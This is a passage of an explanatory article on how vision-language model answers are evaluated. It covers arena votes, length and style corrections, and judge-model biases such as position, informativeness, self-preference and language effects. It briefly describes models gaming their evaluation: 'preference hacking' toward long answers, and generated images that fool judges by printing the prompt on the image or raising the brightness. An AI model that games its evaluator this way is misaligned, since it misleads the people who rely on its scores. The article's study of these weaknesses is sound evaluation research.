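When people want different things, a majority vote may not produce a ranking at all. Add a third caption of the street photo, the lively caption: "Two brothers race a red bus home through the rain." The model that wrote it can't know that the cyclists are brothers, that they are racing or that they are going home. Three voters rank the captions:

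| Voter | What the voter wants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | No invented facts | Short | Rich | Lively |
| Eli | Plenty of detail | Rich | Lively | Short |
| Farah | A quick, enjoyable read | Lively | Short | Rich |

Each voter's ranking is consistent. But Dana and Farah prefer the short caption to the rich one, Dana and Eli prefer the rich one to the lively one, and Eli and Farah prefer the lively one to the short one. Every caption loses one comparison by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785 (*Arrow's Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

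No single score per caption can fit these majorities, because the short caption would have to outscore the rich one, the rich one would have to outscore the lively one, and the lively one would have to outscore the short one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no exact ties and no such cycle, some set of scores always puts the answers in the majority's order. They also simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle. Real voters' rankings aren't random, so the true share could be higher or lower.

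Pointwise marks can break the cycle, but the winner then depends on how each voter uses the scale:

| Voter | Short | Rich | Lively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Eli | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Farah | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **11** | **10** |

The short caption wins because Dana uses more of the scale than the others. If Dana had given 5, 4 and 3, and Eli 1, 5 and 3, the totals would be 10, 12 and 11. The rich caption would then win, even though each person would still rank the captions in the same order. Dana's wide range may reflect strong feelings about invented facts or just a habit of giving low marks.

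Real arena votes don't fit a single score per model either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 text-only models in Chatbot Arena. As with models A, B and C in the previous section, the gaps between models didn't add up, and the mismatch was larger than chance could explain. There can still be a clear winner. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model in Chatbot Arena data, even though the full set of results didn't fit a consistent order.

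### Users against experts

Chou and colleagues measured how often people agree about VLMs' answers. Their VisionArena dataset includes 30,000 battles between 17 VLMs, with votes from about 14,000 users. Three experts, all PhD students, also voted on 100 of these battles.

| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| A user and an expert | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Two experts | 0.77 | 0.59 |

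Much of the disagreement is about whether a difference is big enough to matter, since agreement is much lower when ties count as verdicts. Users agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other, and with only 100 battles, the gap of 3 to 5 points could be chance. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't prove that users are worse judges, because the user who uploaded the image knows what the question was for and the expert has to guess.

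Other studies have found similar levels of agreement. CapArena's annotators, who had written guidelines, agreed on 78% of caption pairs by one count and 68% by another. Lu and colleagues found that users and two experts agreed on average 72.5% of the time on 100 votes from WildVision, with a kappa of 0.59.

### The best score a judge can reach

Disagreement between people limits how well any judge can match them. Take the figure of 0.77 for two experts without ties. It could arise in very different ways:

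- **Mild disagreement everywhere.** On every pair, 87% of experts would choose the same answer. Two random experts then agree in 0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77 of cases. A judge that always picks the majority's answer matches a random expert 87% of the time.
- **Unanimity on some pairs and an even split on others.** Experts all agree on 54% of pairs and divide equally on the rest. Two of them again agree in 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.77 of cases. But no judge can do better than a coin toss on the divided pairs, so the best possible score is 77%.

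The highest possible score is therefore between 77% and 87%, and the agreement figure alone can't narrow that range. With ties included, the same reasoning gives a range of 59% to 75%. A judge that matches single experts on 75% of pairs without ties is close to the limit, although it may seem to get a quarter of them wrong.

For this reason, a judge model's agreement with people means little without knowing how well people agree with each other on the same items. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports both for text answers to questions about culture. On a rubric for task quality, the judge models' scores correlated with individual people's at 0.418, while people's scores correlated with each other's at only 0.474, so the judges reached 88% of the human level. On two more subjective rubrics, they reached 58% and 66%.

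### Rankings agree more than votes do

Chou and colleagues also had four experts vote on 516 battles and calculated ratings from these votes alone. The experts' ratings correlated with the users' at 0.88 (Pearson), and the two rankings at 0.87 (Spearman). This is the effect described in the first section, where random disagreements on single items largely cancel out in a ranking. Users and experts may agree more closely than these figures suggest, because the experts' ratings rest on about 60 votes per model and the noise in such small samples lowers the correlation.

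But if users and experts share a weakness for long answers, both rankings will contain it and the correlation will still be high.

An average can also hide differences between individuals. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena's text side. The mean correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users.

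The evidence for this is weak. These users submitted an average of 59 queries, so each of the 20 models appeared only about six times per user. Individual rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same tastes. The large difference between two methods applied to the same votes also suggests noise. Simulating users who all have average tastes and cast the same number of votes would show how much of the gap is real.

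### Adding length to the rating formula

To find out what the votes reward, one can add the style of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, just as Arena does with the advantage of the left-hand side. With length as the only feature, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A − *g* × *z*)/400))

Here *z* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *g* is the number of rating points that one unit of *z* is worth. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, start from the relative difference:

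(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length between two answers is divided by their combined length. This gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The result is then rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference between two answers. Bold text, lists and headers each get a similar term.

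The program estimates *g* together with the ratings. It can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model because each model's answers vary in length. If a model's longer answers win more often than the ratings alone predict, *g* is positive.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points, and X's answers are always one unit longer. Across all VisionArena battles, Chou and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.27 on the natural-logarithm scale. Multiplying by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts this to 47 points. Correcting for length therefore reduces X's lead from 70 points to 23. If both models wrote answers of the same length, X would win about 53% of the votes.

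For captions, the coefficient is 0.46, or 80 points. If the same 60% came from votes on captions, the correction would put X 10 points behind Y.

The last column of the next table shows how often an answer that is one unit longer would win if the two models were otherwise equal:

| Type of request | Length coefficient | In points | Wins by the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 0.46 | 80 | 61% |
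| Creative writing | 0.36 | 63 | 59% |
| Humor | 0.30 | 52 | 57% |
| **All requests** | **0.27** | **47** | **57%** |
| Reading text in an image | 0.25 | 43 | 56% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 35 | 55% |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 35 | 55% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 33 | 55% |
| Identifying objects, people or places | 0.17 | 30 | 54% |

Chou and colleagues suspect that length matters most for captions because VLMs usually get the main content right, leaving voters to decide on style. Consistent with this, users rejected both answers in 11% of battles about captions and 31% of those about homework. Formatting mattered much less than length. The overall coefficient was 0.05 for bold text and slightly below zero for lists and headers.

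InternVL2-26B was the highest-rated open model, ninth overall and seventh for captions, but it fell in most categories after the correction for length and formatting. Its answers on a benchmark of 500 arena prompts averaged 515 tokens, compared with 201 for Claude 3 Opus, which was one place above it overall before the correction. Claude 3 Haiku, whose answers averaged 155 tokens, rose in most categories after the correction. Chou and colleagues raise the possibility of "preference hacking", in which developers train models to write long or neatly formatted answers because these win votes, though they add that this isn't necessarily bad.

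### Should a ranking remove the effect of style?

Li and colleagues argue for removing the effect of style from ratings by imagining two models. One gives correct but terse answers, and the other is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. Readers can't tell from a single rating which is which. When Li and colleagues corrected the text leaderboard for style in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), corrected ratings have been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

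The best argument on this side is that length is easy to change. Anyone can ask a model for a longer caption, but no prompt will give it an ability it lacks, such as reading charts. If a developer can gain 80 points on captions just by making them longer, the ranking becomes less useful for choosing a model. Voters may also forgive errors in a polished answer. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, a study of deliberately flawed text answers, annotators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

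The best counterargument is that a better answer often has to be longer. A caption that mentions the bakery needs more words than one that leaves it out, and a reader who wants to know about the bakery is right to prefer the longer caption. Li and colleagues concede that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

Other corrections raise the same problem. Chou and colleagues also measured the effect of the number of named entities in an answer, and found it strongest when users asked the model to identify something. An answer that names a painting's artist and museum has more named entities, and those names may be what the user wanted. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended Arena's correction to the tone of an answer and warned that answers with a positive tone may also be of higher quality.

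The correction may hide some of InternVL's real quality. CapArena told annotators to prefer the shorter of two equally informative captions, and InternVL2-26B still did much better there than most open models. When GPT-4o judged the 500 arena prompts with a prompt that asked for concise answers, it also ranked InternVL2-26B above Claude 3 Opus, though judge models have their own length bias.

A regression can't settle the dispute. As with CapArena's votes, a preference for length could produce the same coefficient as a preference for the correct details that longer captions tend to contain. The correction removes a bias if voters prefer length itself, but it penalises models for giving more information if voters prefer the details. A term for the number of correct details would help to separate the two preferences, but someone would have to count those details in thousands of answers.

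Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied the same problem in *What Wins a Vote?*, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena for text-only models. Correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's own leaderboard, which corrects for length and formatting, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Expecting GPT-5.3 to lead is not independent evidence that the correction improved the ranking.

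Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models:

| Compar:IA ranking | Spearman correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.717 |
| Corrected for formatting | 0.703 |
| Corrected for formatting, length and language | 0.635 |

Correcting the votes for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, though each difference could be due to chance. So there is no sign that the correction brings the ranking closer to measured ability. This doesn't show that the raw votes are better, since a benchmark may miss much of what makes an answer useful.

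One result suggests that some formatting influences votes mainly through first impressions. When users voted after a single question, a response with more bold text than its rival, by a typical margin, had 15.8% higher odds of winning. After several questions this fell to 3.1%, while the effect of a varied vocabulary hardly changed. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

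An experiment could measure the effect of style directly by showing voters the same content in different forms, such as a caption with and without padding. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials. Even with trial results, someone would have to decide whether a clear layout counts as part of a good answer. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which at least shows readers how much a model's rank depends on that decision.

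### The choices behind a pointwise score

Pointwise scores depend on an answer key that people write, and those people disagree too. The scores can seem more objective because everyone who applies the same key gets the same result.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) asked five people to label 225 statements as true, false or impossible to tell, first from a short description of a photo and later from the photo itself. All five agreed on 105 statements when they had the description but on only 92 when they had the photo, even though a photo contains more information. With the photo, disagreement rose for 85 statements and fell for 63, which isn't enough to show that photos make disagreement worse.

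A benchmark would usually use the majority label as the answer key. On the 217 statements that had a majority label when annotators saw the photos, the average annotator would score only 83% against a key they had helped to make. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because annotators' average confidence was 4.8 out of 6 when they split three to two, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. The dispute rate is probably higher than in a typical benchmark, because Riedler and colleagues chose statements that an earlier dataset had labelled impossible to tell from the description.

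The choice of reference similarly affects a caption's score. A caption of the street photo that mentions the bus and the cyclists but not the bakery loses marks for an omission only if the reference mentions the bakery.

A rubric's author chooses what to reward by setting the weights. For the question about a child learning to ride, the rubric in the second section gave 3 points for the wet road, 2 for the bus pulling out and 1 for the lack of a cycle lane. An answer that mentions only the wet road scores 3/6, and so does one that mentions only the bus and the cycle lane. The first answer would win by 4/7 to 3/7 if the wet road were worth 4 points, and lose by 2/5 to 3/5 if it were worth 2. Graders who follow the rubric will agree almost perfectly whatever the weight, so high agreement doesn't show that the weight was right.

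Disagreement is easier to see when people give overall marks instead of votes. HelpSteer2's annotators gave each text answer its own mark from 1 to 5, and their marks implied conflicting preferences in 24% of pairs. In MultiPref, whose annotators compared the answers directly, preferences conflicted in 39% of pairs. The datasets differ in their prompts, answers and number of annotators, so these figures don't show that marks produce less disagreement than votes. Both datasets originally included only combined labels, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues published the individual labels, so other researchers can now see where the annotators disagreed.

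## Biases of models used as judges

A judge model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so unlike a person, it can judge the same two captions afresh. Researchers can therefore change one thing about the pair, such as the order of the captions, and see whether the verdict changes. These tests have revealed several biases.

### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its position, such as being listed first. To test for it, the evaluator shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose a judge picks the rich caption of the street photo when that caption comes first. If the judge picks it again after the swap, the order made no difference. If the judge switches to the short caption, it has picked the first caption both times.

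*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applied this test to VLMs that judge generated images. Each judge saw two images for the same prompt and picked the better one, and human preferences served as the answer key:

| Judge | Original order | Reversed order | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 |

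Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most accurate of the three, but it still loses 30.2 points when the images change places.

This gap reveals a bias only if the preferred image is in one position more often than the other in the original order. If the preferred images were evenly split between the two positions, a judge that always picked the first image would score 50% in both orders, and the gap would be 0. Counting the verdicts that change when the order is reversed avoids this problem.

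*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 text-only judges in seven languages by swapping the order of the two responses in each comparison. On average, the judges kept their verdict after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. They picked the first position both times in 15.0% and the second position both times in 4.2%. The best judges kept far more of their verdicts, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 87.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 86.8% and GPT-5 at 83.2%. Qwen3-32B kept only 68.1%, although it had almost no average bias towards either position.

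Some of these changes may be random, since a judge can give different verdicts even when the order stays the same. Asking the judge twice in the same order would show how many are random. Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one reply per order, so their figures combine position bias with chance.

The size of the bias also depends on the task. Qwen3-VL 8B had a gap of 34.6 points on generated images, but only 2.5 points in *Lost in Translation*, where it compared text answers to questions about images. In the same test, the gap was 36.4 points for Qwen3-VL 4B and 55.9 for InternVL3.5 2B. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the swap test for each new task and judge.

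The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders, count a win only if the same answer wins twice, and treat all other pairs as ties. This stops answers from gaining an advantage by appearing first, but it can't show which answer is better when the judge's choice depends on the order. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would produce only ties.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* also tried to make the judge's verdicts steadier by giving it a rubric. For each pair of images with a known preference, a model writes five candidate rubrics explaining why one image is better. A second call checks whether each rubric leads to the known preference. If a rubric doesn't, the model revises it up to five times and discards it if it still fails. A final call merges the surviving rubrics into one, which goes into the judge's prompt.

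These rubrics narrowed the gap by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. The gap narrowed much more when the model also received examples of human preferences, with reasons, before it wrote the rubrics. It fell to 10.3 points for Qwen3-VL 8B, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 8.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 49.9% to 79.8%.

Its average accuracy over both orders also rose from 67.2% to 85.0%, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, the best specially trained model in the comparison. The examples came from the same benchmark's training data, so part of the gain may come from learning what its annotators like. A test with images and annotators from other sources would show how much of the gain carries over.

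Pointwise scoring judges one answer at a time, but the prompt often contains two inputs, such as a caption and a reference, and their order can affect the score. In *PAIRBENCH*, Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to rate from 1 to 10 how similar two images were, or how well an image matched a text. They then swapped the two inputs, which should not change the score. They counted a pair as consistent if the two scores differed by at most one point, and as inconsistent if either reply was unusable.

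| Model | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 75.1% |

LLaVA-OneVision's figure makes it look better than it should. Its software always placed the image before the text, so swapping them had no effect in that part of the test. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An evaluator can average the scores from both orders, or at least put every model's caption in the same position so that any effect of order applies to all of them.

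### Length

Length bias is a preference for an answer because it is longer. People often pick the longer answer too, so Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with people on the same text answers. The judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people in 60.2%.

The difference came from pairs of answers with very different lengths. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. As with arena votes, this comparison can't show whether the judges preferred length itself or the additional content in longer answers.

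Length bias can affect pointwise scores as well as pairwise comparisons. A judge that associates length with effort can give a long caption a 5 and a short one a 3 even when it scores them separately.

An evaluator can try to reduce length bias by telling the judge to ignore length, correcting the ratings for length as arenas do, or padding the shorter answer until both are equally long. Padding can also be used to test whether length is the real cause of the judge's preference.

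### Informativeness

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar et al., 2026) gives the example of a photo of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. One answer correctly states that the photo doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred the first answer, but the judge model picked the second. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the photo didn't show the name.

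They attribute the verdict to informativeness bias, a preference for the more informative answer even when the image contradicts it. An answer is more informative if it adds more to a minimal reply, such as facts or explanations.

**Removing the image.** A judge that relied heavily on the image should do much worse without it. Zou and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers from the 2024 MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark:

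| Judge | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65.28% | 62.46% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 58.95% | 59.96% |

On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs that are hard for small VLMs, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.12% to 57.92% when the image was removed. The image helped more when the less informative answer was the better one, and removing it strengthened the preference for more informative answers by up to 18.6 points.

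**Measuring the bias.** GPT-4o read each question and both answers, without the image, and picked the more informative answer. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, it agreed with human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. Zou and colleagues then divided the pairs into those where people had preferred the more informative answer and those where they had preferred the less informative one:

informativeness bias = accuracy when the richer answer is better − accuracy when the richer answer is worse

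A judge that always picked the richer answer would have a bias of 100 points, and one that tossed a coin would have a bias of about 0. The results on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs were:

| Judge | Richer answer is better | Richer answer is worse | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
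| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

When the richer answer is worse, all five do worse than a coin toss.

People have a bias of 0 in the study only because their own votes are the answer key. A second group of people would disagree with some of those votes, perhaps more often when the winning answer says less. The second group's accuracy on the two kinds of pair would be a fairer baseline. Zou and colleagues also changed votes that they considered mistaken. In one case, people had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the scene had many more than 27. Such corrections may be right, but they can increase the measured bias if other people would have agreed with the original vote.

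**Changing the mix of pairs.** Overall accuracy hides the bias as long as the richer answer is usually better. If *r* is the share of pairs in which it is worse, then

accuracy = (1 − *r*) × accuracy when richer is better + *r* × accuracy when richer is worse

The richer answer is the worse one in 32% of the benchmark's pairs. GPT-4o judges 26.3% of those pairs correctly and 85.3% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4%. If the richer answer were worse in half the pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy would be only 55.8%. Zou and colleagues confirmed this by removing pairs until the two kinds were equally common, which lowered the judges' accuracy to around 55%.

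They argue that the balanced figure better reflects how good the judges are. This figure is a useful stress test, but the right mix depends on the models being evaluated. If two models rarely invent details, the more detailed answer will usually be better and the bias will do little harm. If one model often invents details and the other is cautious, the same judge could rank them in the wrong order.

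**Equalising length.** More informative answers are usually longer, so the judges might just be favouring longer answers. To check, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordy phrasing, without adding information. They kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7.

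Most of the bias remains because padding lengthens an answer without changing its content. Even if "the photo doesn't show the name" were stretched to three sentences, the other answer would still be the only one with a name. The test may slightly overstate the remaining bias, because padding also makes an answer more tedious to read, which gives the judge another reason to reject it.

A judge often knows the right answer, so one remedy is to have it answer the question first and use its reply as a reference. This worked in the park example, but it also led judges to reject correct details that the reference didn't mention, such as the position of a street sign.

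Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, BIRCH, that starts from the two answers instead. The judge checks both against the image, corrects or removes whatever the image doesn't support, and merges the results into one text, the anchor. It then compares the original answers with the anchor. If one answer mentions a "Boeing 747" but the image shows only that the plane is an airliner, the anchor contains "a commercial airliner" and a note that the aircraft model can't be confirmed. Correct details from either answer stay in the anchor, so the judge doesn't treat them as made up.

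Here are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Richer answer is better | Richer answer is worse | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| Corrected anchor | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

Llama 3.2 90B had the largest gain in overall accuracy, at 9.8 points. Weaker models gained less, probably because they made worse corrections. LLaVA-1.6 34B, for example, improved by 2.6 points.

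Even with the anchor, GPT-4o was right less than half the time when the more informative answer was worse. Sometimes the anchor was wrong. In one case, it repeated an answer's figure of 5.2 million when the correct number was 5,200 million. In another case, the question asked what a balloon was filled with. The anchor was correct, but the judge still chose the more informative answer, which didn't say what was in the balloon.

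The newest commercial judges in this study were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. *Lost in Translation* tested GPT-5 on VL-RewardBench and found 81.7% accuracy in English, far above the 61.1% that Zou and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. That suggests newer judges handle such pairs better, but *Lost in Translation* didn't remove the image or separate the pairs by informativeness, so the result doesn't show how biased GPT-5 is.

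The two studies also report different scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56.3% in one and 78.6% in the other, on nearly the same pairs. The changed votes may explain some of this gap, and the prompt may explain more. The usual rubric, which Zou and colleagues took as their starting point, lists accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, so four of its five criteria favour informative answers. The prompt in *Lost in Translation* puts correctness with respect to the image first and includes an instruction to look for unsupported claims. Part of the model's apparent bias may therefore come from the rubric. Running both prompts on the same pairs would settle this.

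Zou and colleagues tested only pairs, but an invented name can also make a single answer seem more helpful and earn it a higher mark. Checking claims one by one should reduce the problem, because the judge must decide whether the inscription exists before giving the answer credit for it.

### Perceptual errors

A judge can also overlook a false statement when both answers are equally detailed. For example, the rich caption of the street photo wrongly says that the nearer cyclist is wearing a yellow helmet. If a second caption differs only in correctly describing him as bareheaded, the judge can tell which is right only from the photo.

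Park and colleagues define perceptual judgment bias as a failure to penalise a response whose description contradicts the image. In terms of scores, the error occurs when

score of the visually wrong response ≥ score of the correct response

Researchers have tested whether judges rely on a response's description of an image instead of the image itself. They took correct responses and changed a colour, a number or a position while leaving the reasoning intact. They also asked the judge directly about the changed detail. When the judge failed to prefer the correct response, they attributed the error to poor perception if it had also answered the question wrongly, and to reliance on the response's description if it had answered correctly.

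| Judge | Errors from poor perception | Errors despite correct perception | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge 7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge 7B, after further training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Better visual perception alone would therefore fix fewer than half of the first two judges' errors. The judges identified the correct response more than 80% of the time when the other response contained both faulty reasoning and a false description, but their accuracy was over 10 points lower when only the description was false. A test with obviously bad answers can therefore overstate how much a judge uses the image.

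The remedy was to train judges on about 3,000 sets of three responses: one correct, one with a visual error, and one with both a visual error and bad reasoning. The judge ranked the responses in each set and received a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 or 1/3 for a partly right order, and 0 for the reverse order.

Training made the judges better at marking single answers as well as comparing pairs, although it never showed them a correct mark. Flex-Judge's overall correlation with human marks rose from 0.404 to 0.466, and its pairwise accuracy without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. Qwen3-VL 4B's correlation rose from 0.419 to 0.457, and its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 69.1%. Both judges are small open models, so the error rates are weak evidence about the best current models. But the bias doesn't depend on showing two answers, because a judge can also give a high mark to a false description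 shown alone.

### Altered images

The image can mislead a judge too. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) studies VLMs that rate how well a generated image matches its prompt. It finds that some changes to the image can raise the score without improving the match, such as increasing the brightness or printing the prompt (e.g. "generate a red dog") on the image.

Image content that biases a judge affects pointwise scoring directly, since the judge rates one image at a time. This matters most when the judged model produces images, because the model could learn to add whatever raises its score. A VLM that writes captions can't alter the photo, but text already in the photo, such as a slogan on a poster, might influence how a judge scores the caption. Scoring the same output with the original image and an altered one is a direct way to check for this bias.

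### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is difficult to measure because the judge's outputs may be better. Suppose a judge gives its own captions a win rate of 70%. If people give the same captions a win rate of 65%, at most 5 of the 20 points above 50% are self-preference.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of text-only judges, compares the scores that a judge gives its own answers with trusted outside judgments of the same answers. By this measure, models showed some self-preference both before and after they were trained to be assistants, as did models that reason at length before answering.

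VLMs have the same bias when they score single outputs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every judge favoured its own outputs to some degree, GPT-4o relatively little and Gemini 2.5 Pro relatively strongly. The bias can extend to related models. When Qwen models judged one another, the judge favoured the related model in nine of the 12 combinations.

Mikhailov and colleagues measured self-preference in pairwise verdicts on text by comparing judges' verdicts with those of people and unrelated judges. In nine of 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-5 had the largest bias, towards answers from GPT-4. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but was biased against GPT-4's by 7.0. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety.

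One remedy is to use a judge from a company whose models are not being evaluated, but this is hard to arrange for a leaderboard that includes every major company's models. Another is to take a majority vote among several judges, so that no single model's preference decides the result.

A majority vote among judges has limited benefit because judges share many errors. In the text experiment, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and people disagreed with it. Their majority vote scored 48.9 on a measure that weights wins for A, wins for B and ties equally, slightly below the 49.4 of the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using judges from different companies may cancel out some self-preference, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

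### Language

A judge can be accurate in English and unreliable in another language. *Lost in Translation* tested this by having Gemini 3 Pro translate questions and answers from VL-RewardBench into 24 languages while the images stayed the same. One photo shows a dog tied to a bench. The first answer describes it correctly, and the second adds an invented inscription, "WATSON BOWL". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite picked the correct answer in English, but in French it picked the second answer and praised its extra detail.

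Kazakh was the worst language, or tied for worst, for half of the 22 judges, though the best judge hardly suffered:

| Judge | English | Kazakh | Average of 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.6% | 62.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |

Position bias can also grow outside English. The average gap between the two answer orders rose from 15.8 to 31.2 points for InternVL3.5 models and from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma 3 models. But Mikhailov and colleagues found more position bias in English than in Hindi, Yoruba or French. The two results are hard to compare because Mikhailov and colleagues used text-only judges, and the answers came from different models in different languages.

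Bad translations may account for some of the drop in accuracy. With weaker translation models, Qwen3-VL 32B's average fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. The judges' ranking stayed the same, which supports comparisons between them. But if even the best translation model is worse at Kazakh, the Kazakh scores will understate how well judges handle answers people wrote in Kazakh.

Training can help here too. After the researchers trained Qwen3-VL 8B on preferences translated into many languages, it was 14 points more accurate than a version that gave only a verdict and 10 points more accurate than one that also gave a reason. These are overall gains, so they don't show that the weaker languages caught up with English.

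The study used only pairs, but pointwise marks have an additional problem. Both answers in a pair are usually in the same language, so a judge that is harsher on Kazakh is harsher on both, and the comparison may still be correct. With pointwise marks, the same harshness would make a model look worse in Kazakh than in English even if its answers were equally good. Comparing marks across languages therefore requires human marks in each language to measure how strict the judge is.

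### Explanations for wrong verdicts

Evaluators often ask a judge to explain its verdict, hoping to improve the decision or expose a bad one. Explanations sometimes improve accuracy. In *Lost in Translation*, two small Qwen3-VL models lost 2.2 and 4 points when they gave a verdict without a reason. Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking text-only judges for reasons helped slightly when one request covered all the criteria and hurt slightly when each criterion had a separate request.

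Explanations are much less useful for spotting errors. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people only the judges' explanations, without the questions or answers, and asked which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%. The explanations were consistent with the verdicts, but that doesn't show the verdicts were correct. For the dog on the bench, a reader would have to look at the photo to discover that the inscription doesn't exist.

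## Pointwise and pairwise judging tested against each other

The caption study by Cheng and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the pairwise format from GPT-4o's ability as a judge. To separate them, researchers have to give the same judge both tasks. Pairwise judging does better in most such tests with images. In two studies of text answers with misleading features, pointwise judging did better, at least for some kinds of answer.

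### GPT-4V in both formats

In a 2024 test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4V's scores had a correlation of 0.490 with people's scores, and its pairwise judgments were 77.3% accurate when ties were excluded. The researchers concluded that VLMs were much better at comparing answers than at scoring them.

There is a rough way to put these two figures on the same scale. If two sets of marks follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, they put two randomly chosen answers in the same order with probability

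1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

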